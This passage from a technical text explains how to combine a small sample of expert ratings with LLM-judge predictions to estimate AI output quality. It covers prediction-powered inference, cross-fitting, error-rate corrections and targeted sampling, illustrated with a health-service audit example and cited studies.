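The predictor is equally good in every row, and extra raters only make its accuracy easier to measure. With 100 test answers and one rating each, the estimate of its correlation with quality has a standard error of about 0.08. Three ratings per answer reduce that to 0.06. Spreading the same 300 ratings over 300 different answers would reduce it slightly further, to 0.05, but only if the service already knew the reliability of the ratings. To estimate the reliability, the service needs repeat ratings on at least some of the answers. If the reliability were 0.5 instead of 0.6, a measured correlation of 0.6 would imply a correlation with quality of 0.85 instead of 0.77.

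The formula also assumes that clinicians' errors are independent. If the clinicians all give too much credit for length, that preference is part of Q as defined here, and a predictor that shares it will get a higher correlation.

### Thirty articles and 27 editors

Many organizations have far fewer rated items than the health service. A European Perspective, a project of European public broadcasters, receives about 2,000 news stories a day, more than its editors can read. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) examined whether language models could pick out the stories that editors value. They drew 30 articles at random and invited 30 experienced editors to score them on four criteria: in-depth analysis, diversity of voices, relevance across borders, and a forward-looking approach. Twenty-seven took part, but many skipped articles and one rated only one, so about 31% of the scores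 were missing.

Eight language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, scored the same articles using prompts that described each criterion in more detail than the editors' guide. The models received no rated examples, so the expert ratings were used to test the models but not to train them.

Scores averaged over many editors were fairly reliable, from 0.75 for the forward-looking criterion to 0.94 for in-depth analysis. If 15 editors contributed to each average, the formula above implies that one editor's forward-looking score had a reliability of only about 0.16. The editors also differed greatly in severity. One gave an average diversity score of 0.18 and another gave 3.2. Since they rated different numbers of articles, an article's average partly depends on who read it.

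Mel and Noir found that the models matched the editors better on depth and cross-border relevance than on the two more subjective criteria. Rater noise explains at most part of this difference, because a model can still reach a correlation of 0.86 with ratings that have a reliability of 0.75.

They then compared each model's top five articles with the editors' top five. The best two models, Qwen 72B and Mistral NeMo, each picked four of the editors' five. (The paper reports a 75% overlap, which is impossible with five articles.) A model choosing at random would match four or more less than once in a thousand tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation, even for the best of eight models.

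The evidence doesn't support much beyond that. Three other models matched three articles, only one fewer than the best two, which is too small a difference to choose between them. The remaining three matched two articles, and random choice would do at least that well 18% of the time. If a model's scores had a correlation of 0.6 with the editors' on 30 articles, the 95% interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.79, which includes both mediocre and excellent agreement. Thirty articles are also too few to show how a model handles a subject that appears in one story out of fifty, and they leave almost nothing for training once some are set aside for testing.

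The panel rated too few articles, so adding editors would not have helped. It did roughly 550 readings. With three editors per article, those readings would have covered about 180 articles and narrowed that interval to between about 0.5 and 0.7. That would also have been enough articles to fit a small regression on some and test it on the rest.

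## Combining ratings with predictions to estimate the average

At the end of a month, the health service has clinicians' ratings for 600 randomly chosen answers and a predictor that can score all 200,000. The service can get a better estimate of the average rating by combining the ratings and predictions than by using either alone, provided that it trained the predictor on ratings other than these 600, such as those from earlier months.

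### Precise but possibly wrong

Suppose the predictions for the unrated answers average 4.10 and have a standard deviation of 0.6. With 199,400 predictions, the standard error of their average is about 0.001, so the usual formula gives a 95% interval from 4.097 to 4.103. This formula doesn't account for errors in the predictor. If the predictor rates answers 0.2 points too high on average, the true average is about 3.90 and the interval misses it, as some of the intervals based on GPT-4.1's predictions did at Penda Health.

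*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured how often such intervals miss. It used data from translation competitions in which people had scored every translation, so the true difference between any two systems was known. Intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, an LLM judge, should have contained that difference 95% of the time but did so about 30% of the time.

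A judge's errors can reverse a ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a judge that marks other models' answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own. Suppose the other models correctly answer every question the judge does, and some that the judge gets wrong. They lose a mark for each of those extra correct answers, so the best model comes last. The effect was weaker with real models, but the order still changed a lot when Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, marked the ten best models.

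A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time could still overestimate one system's pass rate by 15 percentage points and underestimate another's by 15.

### Measuring the predictor's error

On the 600 rated answers, the predictions average 4.12 and the clinicians' ratings average 3.90, so the predictions are 0.22 points too high on average. Because the service drew these answers at random, the predictions for the other answers are probably also too high by about 0.22 on average. The corrected estimate for the month is therefore 4.10 − 0.22 = 3.88.

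This method is *prediction-powered inference*, a name that comes from a 2023 paper in *Science* by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues. Survey statisticians have long used similar corrections. The general version gives the predictions a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × (mean prediction on unrated answers) + mean of (rating − λ × prediction) on rated answers

A weight of 0 gives the clinicians' plain average, 3.90, and a weight of 1 gives 3.88. Rearranging the terms makes the method easier to understand:

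estimate = mean rating + λ × (mean prediction on unrated answers − mean prediction on rated answers)

The predictions average 0.02 higher on the rated answers than on the unrated ones. This suggests that the clinicians happened to rate slightly better answers than usual, so the estimate moves down a little from 3.90.

The second formula also shows why the estimate is unbiased. Over many repeated random draws, the rated and unrated answers would have the same mean prediction on average, so the difference in brackets would average zero, even after multiplying by a fixed weight. That leaves the mean rating, which is unbiased because the sample is random. Even predictions barely related to the ratings would add no bias, though they probably wouldn't make the estimate much more precise.

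### Choosing the weight

Let Y be a rating and F a prediction, with *n* rated and *U* unrated answers. The variance of the estimate is:

Var(Y)/n − 2λ Cov(Y, F)/n + λ² Var(F) × (1/n + 1/U)

Cov(Y, F) is the covariance, which equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The first term is the variance of the clinicians' plain average. The second is the benefit of using predictions that rise and fall with the ratings, and the third is the cost of the extra variation that the predictions bring with them. Setting the slope with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

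λ* = Cov(Y, F) / ((1 + n/U) × Var(F))

With 600 rated and 199,400 unrated answers, 1 + n/U is 1.003, so the best weight is almost exactly the slope of the line that best predicts ratings from predictions. If ratings rise by 0.6 points on average for each one-point increase in the prediction, the weight should be about 0.6.

The table shows why the weight matters. In every row, predictions and ratings have a correlation of 0.6 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The last two columns give the effective sample size of 600 ratings.

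| Standard deviation of predictions | Best weight | Effective sample size at weight 1 | Effective sample size at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 938 | 938 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 750 | 938 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 414 | 938 |

The predictor in the bottom row spreads its scores too widely, as a judge that gives mostly 1s and 5s might. With a weight of 1, the service's estimate would be worse than if it had ignored the predictor. With the best weight, the estimate is never worse than one from the ratings alone. Gao and colleagues point out that even scores that tend to fall when human ratings rise can help, because the best weight is then negative.

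### What the predictions are worth

Putting the best weight into the variance formula, and assuming many unrated answers, gives a simple result in terms of the correlation ρ:

variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(Y)/n

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²)

The predictions therefore remove a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation. The table applies this to the 600 ratings.

| Correlation | Effective sample size | Margin for the average rating |
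|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | ±0.080 |
| 0.3 | 659 | ±0.076 |
| 0.6 | 938 | ±0.064 |
| 0.77 | 1,500 | ±0.051 |
| 0.9 | 3,160 | ±0.035 |

If the predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the ratings, the managers can report an average of 3.88 with an interval from 3.82 to 3.94. The method also works for the share of acceptable answers, using predicted probabilities instead of predicted ratings. If those probabilities have a correlation of 0.6 with the clinicians' verdicts, the managers need about 700 ratings a month instead of 1,090 for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share from 80% to 75%.

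This service can't achieve the correlation in the bottom row, because the noise in single ratings caps it at about 0.77. Combining the 600 ratings with predictions can therefore give an estimate at most as precise as one from about 1,500 ratings alone.

Predictions also cannot make up for having few clinicians. When the average is meant to represent the whole profession, even a perfect predictor of quality would reduce the standard error with six clinicians only from 0.135 to 0.131. Spreading the ratings over 60 clinicians reduces it far more.

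### Results from six translation datasets

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets from WMT, an annual translation competition. Each had between 1,098 and 1,955 source texts, 11 to 17 translation systems, and 25 to 35 automatic measures of quality. The researchers treated the full set of human scores as the truth. In each trial, they drew 20 to 200 texts with human scores and 800 with the human scores hidden, then estimated the difference between two systems. They ran 1,000 trials for each sample size. Intervals that combined human and automatic scores contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower on average than intervals from human scores alone.

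When these comparisons are paired, both systems translate the same texts, so Y becomes the difference between their human scores on a text and F becomes the difference between their automatic scores. When the comparisons are unpaired, the systems translate different texts. Using unpaired texts raised the variance on average by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset, with human scores alone, and by 11% to 167% with automatic scores added.

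Pairing was almost always better, but it reduced how much the automatic scores could help. On the Czech–Ukrainian data, their average correlation with human scores was 0.43 for single translations and only 0.25 for differences between two translations of the same text. A plausible reason is that automatic scores distinguish easy texts from hard ones fairly well, and pairing already removes that variation.

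To compare the automatic measures, Gao and colleagues defined a *saving ratio*. For each pair of systems, they squared the correlation between the human and automatic score differences, then averaged over all the pairs. This ratio is approximately the share of human scores that a measure saves without loss of precision. With a ratio of 0.4, for example, 60 human scores would give the same precision as 100. The best measure in each dataset saved between 9% and 19%, so at best 600 human scores would give the same precision as about 740.

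The health service's monthly average concerns one system, and correlations are higher within single systems. There, the best measures had average correlations of 0.40 to 0.57 with human scores. By the same formula, they would save roughly 16% to 32% of the ratings.

The measure that best ranks systems may not save the most ratings. On the English–German data, COMET-20 came first of 31 measures on the competition's own test of agreement with people about which system was better, but tenth on the saving ratio, at 9% compared with 16% for the best measure. A measure can rank systems correctly by getting their averages roughly right, but to save ratings it has to track quality from one text to the next.

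### How many clinician ratings to keep

The service could use the extra precision to buy fewer ratings. Kim works out how many it would need under a *two-stage design*, in which an LLM judge scores all N outputs and people rate a random *n* of them. Let *n** be the number of human ratings that would be enough without the judge, and R² the squared correlation between human ratings and the predictions made from the judge's scores. Kim's variance formula then gives:

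n = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

In Kim's example, the goal is to match the precision of n* = 200 human ratings, and R² is 0.7. If the judge scores 2,000 outputs, people need to rate 65 of them, and if it scores 400, they need to rate 93. However many outputs the judge scores, the number of human ratings needed can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

The health service's predictor has an R² of 0.36. To estimate the monthly average as precisely as 600 ratings would without predictions, the service needs 385 ratings if the predictor scores all 200,000 answers, and 399 if it scores only 6,000. The first 6,000 predictions therefore provide nearly all the benefit to the monthly average.

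The service might still prefer to keep buying 600 ratings, because they also help it find dangerous or unexpected answers. If none of 385 rated answers is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 0.8%, compared with 0.5% if none of 600 is. With only 385 ratings, clinicians would also read fewer of the strange answers that no rubric or predictor covers.

The calculation also depends on a value of R² that usually comes from a small pilot study. Suppose the pilot suggests a correlation of 0.8 and the service buys 217 ratings. If the correlation is really 0.6, the estimate will be as precise as one from about 340 ratings without predictions, instead of the intended 600. The service would learn this only after the month ended, when the interval calculated from that month's data was wider than planned. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R² or trying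 a range of values.

The service can also rate a larger share of some kinds of answer than of others. It then has to divide each rated answer's error by that answer's inclusion probability:

estimate = mean prediction over all N answers + (1/N) × sum over rated answers of (rating − prediction) / inclusion probability

An answer with a 1% chance of being selected represents 100 answers, so its prediction error is multiplied by 100. The estimate stays valid even if the predictor is poor, because the service sets the selection probabilities and so knows them exactly.

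More ratings should go to groups where the predictor is weaker. If ratings vary equally within each group, the best sampling rate for a group is proportional to √(1 − R²). Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 outputs, where the judge's R² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and the target is again the precision of 200 ratings. The best plan needs 94 ratings, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Kim compares this with a plan that needs 195, but that plan takes 150 of them from the first group, which the judge predicts well. Sampling both groups at the same rate would need about 101.

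Carefully choosing how many ratings to take from each group saves little when estimating the overall average. In Kim's comparisons with even sampling, it saved at most 12.9%, when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, and just over 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. The better reason to take extra ratings from a group is that the managers want a separate figure for it.

### When a judge can at most double the ratings

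The effective sample size of 3,160 in the table seems to conflict with a theorem in a paper by Dorner and colleagues, subtitled "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data". The theorem applies to pass-or-fail scores. Let *b* be the share of a system's outputs that truly pass, and *a* the share on which the judge's verdict is correct. If *a* is at least 0.5 and no higher than *b*, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the effective sample size is at most double the number of expert ratings, however many outputs the judge scores.

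Dorner and colleagues also proved that, for pass-or-fail verdicts and a plain random sample, no unbiased method that uses only the verdicts has lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

A judge that meets the theorem's condition, with *a* no higher than *b*, makes at least as many mistakes as a rule that passes every output. That rule is correct on a share *b* of the outputs, because that share really does pass.

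Suppose 80% of the health answers are acceptable and the judge agrees with the clinicians 80% of the time. In the best case, it flags all the unacceptable answers and wrongly flags another 20% of the total. The squared correlation is then 0.375, and 600 ratings count as 960. If the judge instead misses half of the unacceptable answers and wrongly flags an equal number of acceptable ones, it still agrees with the clinicians 80% of the time, but the 600 ratings count as only about 700. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with any level of agreement from 50% to just below 100% can give no gain.

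They intended the condition to describe new models that are better than the available judges, on tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. They also tested cases that don't meet it. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons by experts, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two even when GPT-4 judged somewhat weaker models. The exception was when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain was larger when judges gave probabilities instead of verdicts, and slightly exceeded two for a model 5% less accurate than the judge. The theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges, and both are now far better than the ones tested.

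Larger gains are possible when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system. A judge that makes half as many can increase the effective sample size by a factor of up to four. A judge could be more accurate than the system when checking an answer is easier than writing it, when there is plenty of data for training a specialized predictor, or when a strong model judges a cheap one. The theorem also doesn't cover ratings from 1 to 5, so it doesn't rule out the 3,160. But that figure assumes a correlation of 0.9, and correlations that high seem to be rare. According to Dorner and colleagues, earlier studies seldom increased the effective sample size by more than 50% and never doubled it.

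### Correcting with a judge's error rates

The correction for lay raters' error rates also works for an LLM judge. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let the *true positive rate* (TPR) be the share of unacceptable answers that the judge flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) the share of acceptable answers that it flags:

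share unacceptable = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the judge flags 70% of unacceptable answers, 10% of acceptable ones and 22% of the whole month's, the estimate is 20% unacceptable.

The service has to estimate both rates, and the division magnifies any errors in them. If it uses the month's 600 ratings, it estimates the TPR from only about 120 unacceptable answers. The standard error of the corrected share is then about 2.3 percentage points, larger than the 1.6 points it would get from the clinicians' verdicts alone. Prediction-powered inference with the same ratings and judge gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. It does better because it starts from the clinicians' average and uses the judge only to adjust it, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction uses the ratings only to estimate the two rates.

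If the service already has 6,000 ratings from earlier months, it knows the TPR and FPR well enough to reduce the standard error of the Rogan–Gladen estimate to about 0.7 points without new ratings. The correction can also use a set of rated answers that deliberately includes many bad ones, because the TPR and FPR don't depend on how common bad answers are. Prediction-powered inference would give a valid estimate from such a set only if the service knew each answer's probability of being included.

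Correcting by error rates can mislead because the rates may have changed. If a new version of the system makes subtler mistakes, the judge might flag 60% of unacceptable answers instead of 70%. When 20% of answers are unacceptable, it would flag 20% of all answers, and correcting with the old rates would give an estimate of 16.7%. The interval would not account for this error. Prediction-powered inference is therefore safer for a monthly audit with fresh random ratings. Correcting by error rates is more useful between audits, or where fresh ratings are unavailable.

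*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a judge's error rates to certify that a system fails less often than some limit. The test calculates the share of outputs that the judge would be expected to flag at that limit, then makes the standard stricter to allow for uncertainty in both error rates. This controls the chance of certifying a system that fails too often. The test outperforms one based only on human labels when the judge is good enough, but it detects fewer acceptable systems than prediction-powered inference. Feng and colleagues accept that loss because their method shows how a judge goes wrong, which helps a team choose between judges. A judge that misses dangerous answers needs replacing more urgently than one that raises too many false alarms, even if both save the same number of ratings.

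*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses the two rates in the estimation itself. It also includes a version of the method for judges that, like lay raters, are more accurate on some kinds of output than others.

### Small samples

The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased when the weight is fixed in advance, but the best weight depends on a variance and a covariance that the service has to estimate, usually from the same ratings. This hardly matters with 600 ratings, but with 20 it can make the results look more certain than they are.

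Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons between two systems with no real difference, using 20 human-scored texts and 800 others. A test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so up to 12.3% of the time. When they gave the test the true variances and covariance instead of estimates, the rate stayed between 4.1% and 5.2%, so estimating them was the main cause of the extra false alarms.

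They recommend a *permutation test* for small samples. The test randomly reverses which system counts as better on each text, recalculates the weight and the estimate, and repeats this many times to measure how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one. Its false alarm rate stayed close to 5%, but it assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average, and it detects somewhat fewer real differences.

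Estimating the weight also makes the estimate of the average somewhat less precise. If ratings and predictions follow bell curves, estimating the weight multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − 3). With 12 ratings, the predictions then make the estimate worse unless their correlation with the ratings is above about 0.32. The health service can avoid this problem by using a weight from earlier months. That weight needn't be exact, because one that is 20% too high or too low still gives 96% of the possible reduction in variance.

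### Estimates for groups of answers

The managers may also want a separate average for answers about medicines. The correction for that average has to come from rated answers about medicines, because the overall correction of −0.22 may not fit them. For example, the predictor might be 0.5 points too high on medicines and 0.19 too high on everything else, which averages to 0.22 when medicines make up 10% of the answers. Applying the overall correction would then leave the estimate for medicines 0.28 points too high.

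*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this that can use several signals at once, such as a judge's score, comparisons with other models' answers, the system's stated confidence, and disagreement between judges. Within each group, the method starts from the average of the expert labels, then adjusts for any difference between the signals on the labelled items and the signals on all items in the group, as the health service did for the gap between 4.12 and 4.10.

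Each group gets its own weights, since a signal that predicts quality well in algebra may predict it poorly in geometry. But fitting several weights to a few labels can increase the variance, which doubles in the bell-curve calculation with 12 ratings and five signals. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. When the signals are poor predictors of quality within a group, the estimate falls back to the average of that group's expert labels.

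The reported relative efficiencies for single groups on eight public benchmarks range from 2.73 to 11.03. If those are gains over expert labels alone, the highest would mean that the signals explained about 91% of the variation in correctness. That may be possible for school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where each answer is right or wrong and a strong judge can often solve the problem itself. Clinicians' ratings are too noisy for signals to explain that much of their variation.

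A correlation of 0.6 within a group would help the health service only modestly. In a random sample with about 12 answers on children's medicines, the margin for the share of acceptable answers would fall from 23 percentage points to about 19. With 200 ratings on medicines of all kinds, it would fall from 6.9 points to about 5.5.

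## Using one set of ratings for both measuring and training

The corrected average of 3.88 came from a predictor trained on earlier months' ratings. A new service has no earlier ratings, so its first 600 have to both train and correct the predictor. Training the predictor on all 600 and then correcting it with the same 600 gives a wrong answer.

Suppose the service trains a flexible model on all 600 ratings, and the model memorizes them. On new answers, its predictions average 4.10, which is 0.22 points too high. The service then measures the model's error on the same 600 answers and finds none, because the model is repeating the ratings it was trained on. The correction is zero, so the managers report 4.10 instead of 3.88.

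Milder overfitting mostly makes the margin of error too small. If predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with the ratings the model trained on but only 0.6 with new ones, the usual formula gives a margin of ±0.025 when the correct margin is about ±0.064. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that using the same labels to train and evaluate a model makes the measured errors depend on the training, which biases the correction.

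Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, used the same labels to train and correct a model that estimated how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. They had satellite images of every location but used only 319 to 957 of the labels from field visits. The resulting intervals contained the true figure less often than the intended 90%, though the shortfall shrank as the number of labels grew. Intervals computed without the correction missed the true figure far more often.

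### Splitting the ratings

The service can avoid the problem by training on 400 ratings and auditing with the other 200. This is valid, but auditing with fewer ratings widens the margin for the average rating. The table gives that margin under several designs, assuming that predictions always have a correlation of 0.6 with new ratings.

| Use of the 600 ratings | Margin |
|---|---|
| Train on 400, audit with 200, ignore the predictions | ±0.14 |
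| Train on 400, audit with 200, use the predictions | ±0.11 |
| Audit with all 600, no predictor | ±0.080 |
| Train on 400, audit with 200, then add the average of the 400 | ±0.073 |
| Cross-fit on all 600 | ±0.064 |

The plain split gives a worse estimate than using no predictor. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (Ye, Zhao and Wang, 2025) gives a rule for this: a split improves the estimate only if the squared correlation between predicted and expert ratings exceeds the share of ratings used for training. Here the squared correlation is 0.36 and the share is 0.67.

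Their rule assumes that the training ratings aren't used again in the average, but they can be. If the 400 training ratings were a random sample, their average is also an unbiased estimate for the month. The service can combine it with the estimate from the other 200, giving more weight to the more precise one, which reduces the margin to ±0.073. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) combine estimates this way in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* to avoid wasting the 200 ratings they use to set up their own method.

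### Cross-fitting

*Cross-fitting* does better by letting every rating do both jobs, but never with the same model. Statisticians have used the idea for decades, and Zrnic and Candès adapted it to prediction-powered inference. For the health service, it works like this:

1. Shuffle the 600 rated answers and divide them into ten groups of 60, called *folds*.
2. Train a predictor on the 540 ratings outside the first fold. Repeat for each of the other folds, which gives ten predictors.
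3. Have all ten predictors rate the 199,400 unrated answers, and average all their predictions.
4. Predict each rated answer using only the predictor that didn't train on it. Average the errors (prediction minus rating) over all 600.
5. Subtract the average error from the average prediction.

With K folds and n ratings, the estimate is:

estimate = (1/K) × sum over the K predictors of (mean prediction on unrated answers) − (1/n) × sum over rated answers of (prediction from the predictor that didn't train on it − rating)

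The first predictor was not trained on the first fold or the unrated answers, so the first fold corrects its predictions as fairly as new ratings would. The same is true of the other nine predictors and their folds, so the estimate is unbiased even if all ten predictors are poor.

The margin of error is valid only under a further condition, because the ten predictors share most of their training data and so their errors aren't independent. Zrnic and Candès require the predictors to be *stable*, meaning that as the number of ratings grows, predictors trained on different samples must come to agree with their average, though that average needn't be accurate. If f₁ is one predictor and f̄ is the average, √(K × Var(f₁ − f̄)) has to shrink towards zero. This is harder to satisfy when K, the number of folds, is very large. The condition is hard to verify for a large neural network, but in Zrnic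 and Candès's experiments the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

In those experiments, splitting the labels gave wider intervals than using the labels alone on census data about age, sex and income, while cross-fitting gave narrower intervals than either. In simulations where the features were unrelated to the outcome, using the labels alone did best, because the predictions only added noise. Putting a weight on the predictions protects against this. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the usual formula for the best weight still applies after cross-fitting, at least in large samples.

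*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns about leakage between folds. As with ordinary test data, developers have to keep answers from the same conversation in the same fold. They also have to repeat every choice that relies on ratings within each round of training. If they use all 600 ratings to pick the five most useful judge questions and cross-fit only the final regression, each rating influences its own prediction.

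Cross-fitting also tests the predictor more thoroughly. All 600 ratings serve as test data, so the standard error of the measured correlation falls from about 0.064 with 100 test answers to 0.026. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), a study of AI readers of administrative text, extends this reuse by using one set of human labels to help estimate a total, set rules for accepting machine labels, and choose which texts people should read next. No text's own label affects the prediction for that text.

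### How many ratings to train on

Fitting ten regressions on a judge's scores takes seconds, because the judge scores each answer only once. But fine-tuning ten language models and running each on 199,400 answers could cost more than the clinicians' ratings. A service that can afford only one training run has to decide how many ratings to use for training.

Ye and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between two diminishing returns. Let s be the number of ratings used for training. They assume that the variance of the prediction errors falls along a curve, a × s^(−α) + b, where b is the part that no amount of training removes. The variance of the final estimate is then approximately:

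(a × s^(−α) + b) / (n − s)

Training on more labels reduces the top of the fraction but also the bottom. For wine reviews that critics had scored from 80 to 100, the estimated values were a = 11.06, α = 0.318 and b = 2.17. With 10,000 labels, the formula gave a best training share of 10.3%, and the best share in the tests was 10%. With 600 labels, the same curve would give about 90 labels for training, or 15%. The estimate changes little near the best share, so a rough guess at the share is good enough.

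That fits the finding that AutoMetrics stopped improving after about 80 training examples. If the health service trained on 80 ratings, reached a correlation of 0.6 and audited with the other 520, its margin would be ±0.069, nearly as small as with cross-fitting.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) found similar results in experiments on simulated survey responses, reported in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. Using most of the human responses for the correction gave much better estimates than using them all for fine-tuning, but the best combination raised the effective sample size by only 14%.

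The best share depends on how the remaining ratings are used. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) divided labels for medical image questions between adapting a model and setting a confidence threshold for it. When labels were most plentiful, no uneven split clearly beat an even one. When labels were scarcer, two of the models did better with three-quarters of them used to set the threshold.

The two jobs also need slightly different predictors. A constant error in the predictions doesn't affect the audit, because the correction removes it. Ye and colleagues therefore trained their models to minimize the variance of the errors instead of the mean squared error, which reduced the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42%. A service that also uses predicted ratings to find bad answers would have to remove the constant error from those ratings before comparing them with a fixed standard.

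### Hard answers for training, random answers for auditing

So far, the 600 answers have been a random sample. Developers may prefer to have clinicians rate answers whose ratings are hard to predict, since training on those can improve the predictor more.

Suppose the predictor flags 10% of the month's answers as uncertain. Half of the flagged answers are acceptable, compared with 83.3% of the rest, so 80% are acceptable overall. If clinicians rate 300 answers from each group, they will accept about 150 flagged answers and 250 others, or 67% of the 600 they rate.

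Weighting each rating by the inverse of its selection probability corrects the estimate, as it does for any stratified sample. Each rated answer from the flagged group had a 1.5% chance of being selected, so it stands for about 67 answers. Each of the others had a 0.17% chance and stands for 600. With 150 acceptable answers among those rated in the flagged group and 250 among the rest, the estimated number of acceptable answers is 150 × 66.7 + 250 × 600 = 160,000, which is 80% of the month's answers.

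Without predictions, rating 300 flagged answers for training still widens the margin from 3.2 to 3.8 percentage points, the same as when half the ratings went to answers about medicines. The estimate would be most precise with about 78 ratings from the flagged group, slightly more than the 60 that a random sample would contain on average. Taking 300 instead reduces the audit's precision as much as losing about 180 random ratings would.

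Asking experts to rate the items a model is most uncertain about may not improve the model much. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing uncertain comparisons to train their reward model sometimes worked worse than choosing at random.

### Choosing answers by expected error

Uneven sampling can make the audit more precise when the predictor is much less accurate on some answers than on others. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, derive the best sampling rule for the estimator that divides each rated answer's error by its inclusion probability. With N answers, the variance is:

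(1/N) × (Var(rating) + mean of [(rating − prediction)² × (1/inclusion probability − 1)])

For a fixed number of ratings, this is smallest when each answer's chance of being selected for rating is proportional to the typical size of its prediction error. This extends Kim's rule for groups to single answers. If the predictor is usually wrong by 2 points on one answer and by half a point on another, a clinician should be four times as likely to rate the first.

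Suppose the typical error is 1.6 points on the flagged 10% of answers and 0.65 on the rest, which still gives a correlation of 0.6 overall. Under the rule, about 128 of the 600 ratings then come from the flagged group, and the margin for the average rating falls from ±0.064 to ±0.060.

The service has to predict these errors, and if it gives an answer too small a chance of selection, a single rating can badly distort the monthly average. Suppose the predictor gives an answer a 4.5 with high confidence, so the service sets its chance of selection at 1 in 100,000. If the answer is selected and a clinician rates it 1, the error of −3.5 is multiplied by 100,000 and divided by 200,000, which lowers the monthly average by 1.75 points. With the ordinary 0.3% chance, the same rating would have lowered it by 0.006.

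Giving some answers zero probability of being rated by a clinician is worse, because nothing will reveal the predictor's errors on them. For example, the predictor might rate 5% of the answers at 4.5 when they deserve a 2. If the service never sends any of these to a clinician, the estimated average will be 0.125 too high, however many other answers the clinicians rate.

Zrnic and Candès protect against both problems by mixing the targeted rule with random sampling. With an even mix, every answer keeps at least half its ordinary chance of being picked, here 0.15%, so no error counts for more than twice its ordinary weight.

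They tested the method on survey, census and protein data, and measured how many labels it saved at the same precision.

| Estimate | Saving over random labels alone | Saving over random labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | Over 85% | About 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
| Relationship between age and income | About 80% | Over 60% |
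| Relationship between two properties of proteins | Over 75% | 20% to 25% |

In the Biden row, the predictions alone would save about 80% with random sampling, and choosing whom to ask adds about five percentage points. The totals overstate the savings, because the survey and census models had trained on half of the available data, and those labels didn't count towards the budget.

With a survey model trained on only ten responses, targeted sampling could do worse than random sampling. When the researchers retrained the model after every 100 new responses, targeted sampling needed roughly 30% to 35% fewer labels than random sampling. This is another safe way to use a rating twice, because each new rating tests the current predictor before it helps train the next one.

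Later work has tried to make targeted sampling less sensitive to poor estimates of uncertainty. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) notes that such estimates can produce wide intervals, and proposes a more robust method. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn the sampling rule from data instead of relying directly on the model's uncertainty scores.

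### What the judge costs

These methods treat predictions as free. Angelopoulos and colleagues include the price of the cheap rater and work out how often to consult the expensive one. If the choice is random, the best rate is:

√((cost of cheap rating / cost of expert rating) × (mean squared error / (variance of expert ratings − mean squared error)))

If a judge's score costs 1 cent, an expert rating costs $5, and the squared error and variance are the service's figures of 0.64 and 1, the rate is about 6%. The service would collect 600 expert ratings and have the judge score about 10,000 answers. It would still need scores for the other 190,000 if it wanted to find the bad answers among them. When the cheap rater's squared error approaches the variance of the expert ratings, it is best to use only expert ratings.

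They also derive a targeted version, which consults the expert more often where the judge is less reliable, and always when the judge's expected error exceeds a threshold. This version needed about 40% of the budget required by the expert alone to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena comparisons. But the expert in this test was another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the result doesn't show a 60% saving on human experts.

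On a question-answering task with human labels, combining both raters helped, but targeting added little over random selection. The cheap rater's uncertainty scores varied too little to distinguish hard cases from easy ones. On several tasks, targeting would have helped more if the researchers had known the cheap rater's true errors, so better uncertainty estimates might eventually make it worthwhile. Random selection at a well-chosen rate was the more dependable improvement.

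### When earlier ratings steer later ones

Websites that rank AI models by public vote often use the votes so far to choose which pair of models to show next. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how to combine such votes with an LLM judge.

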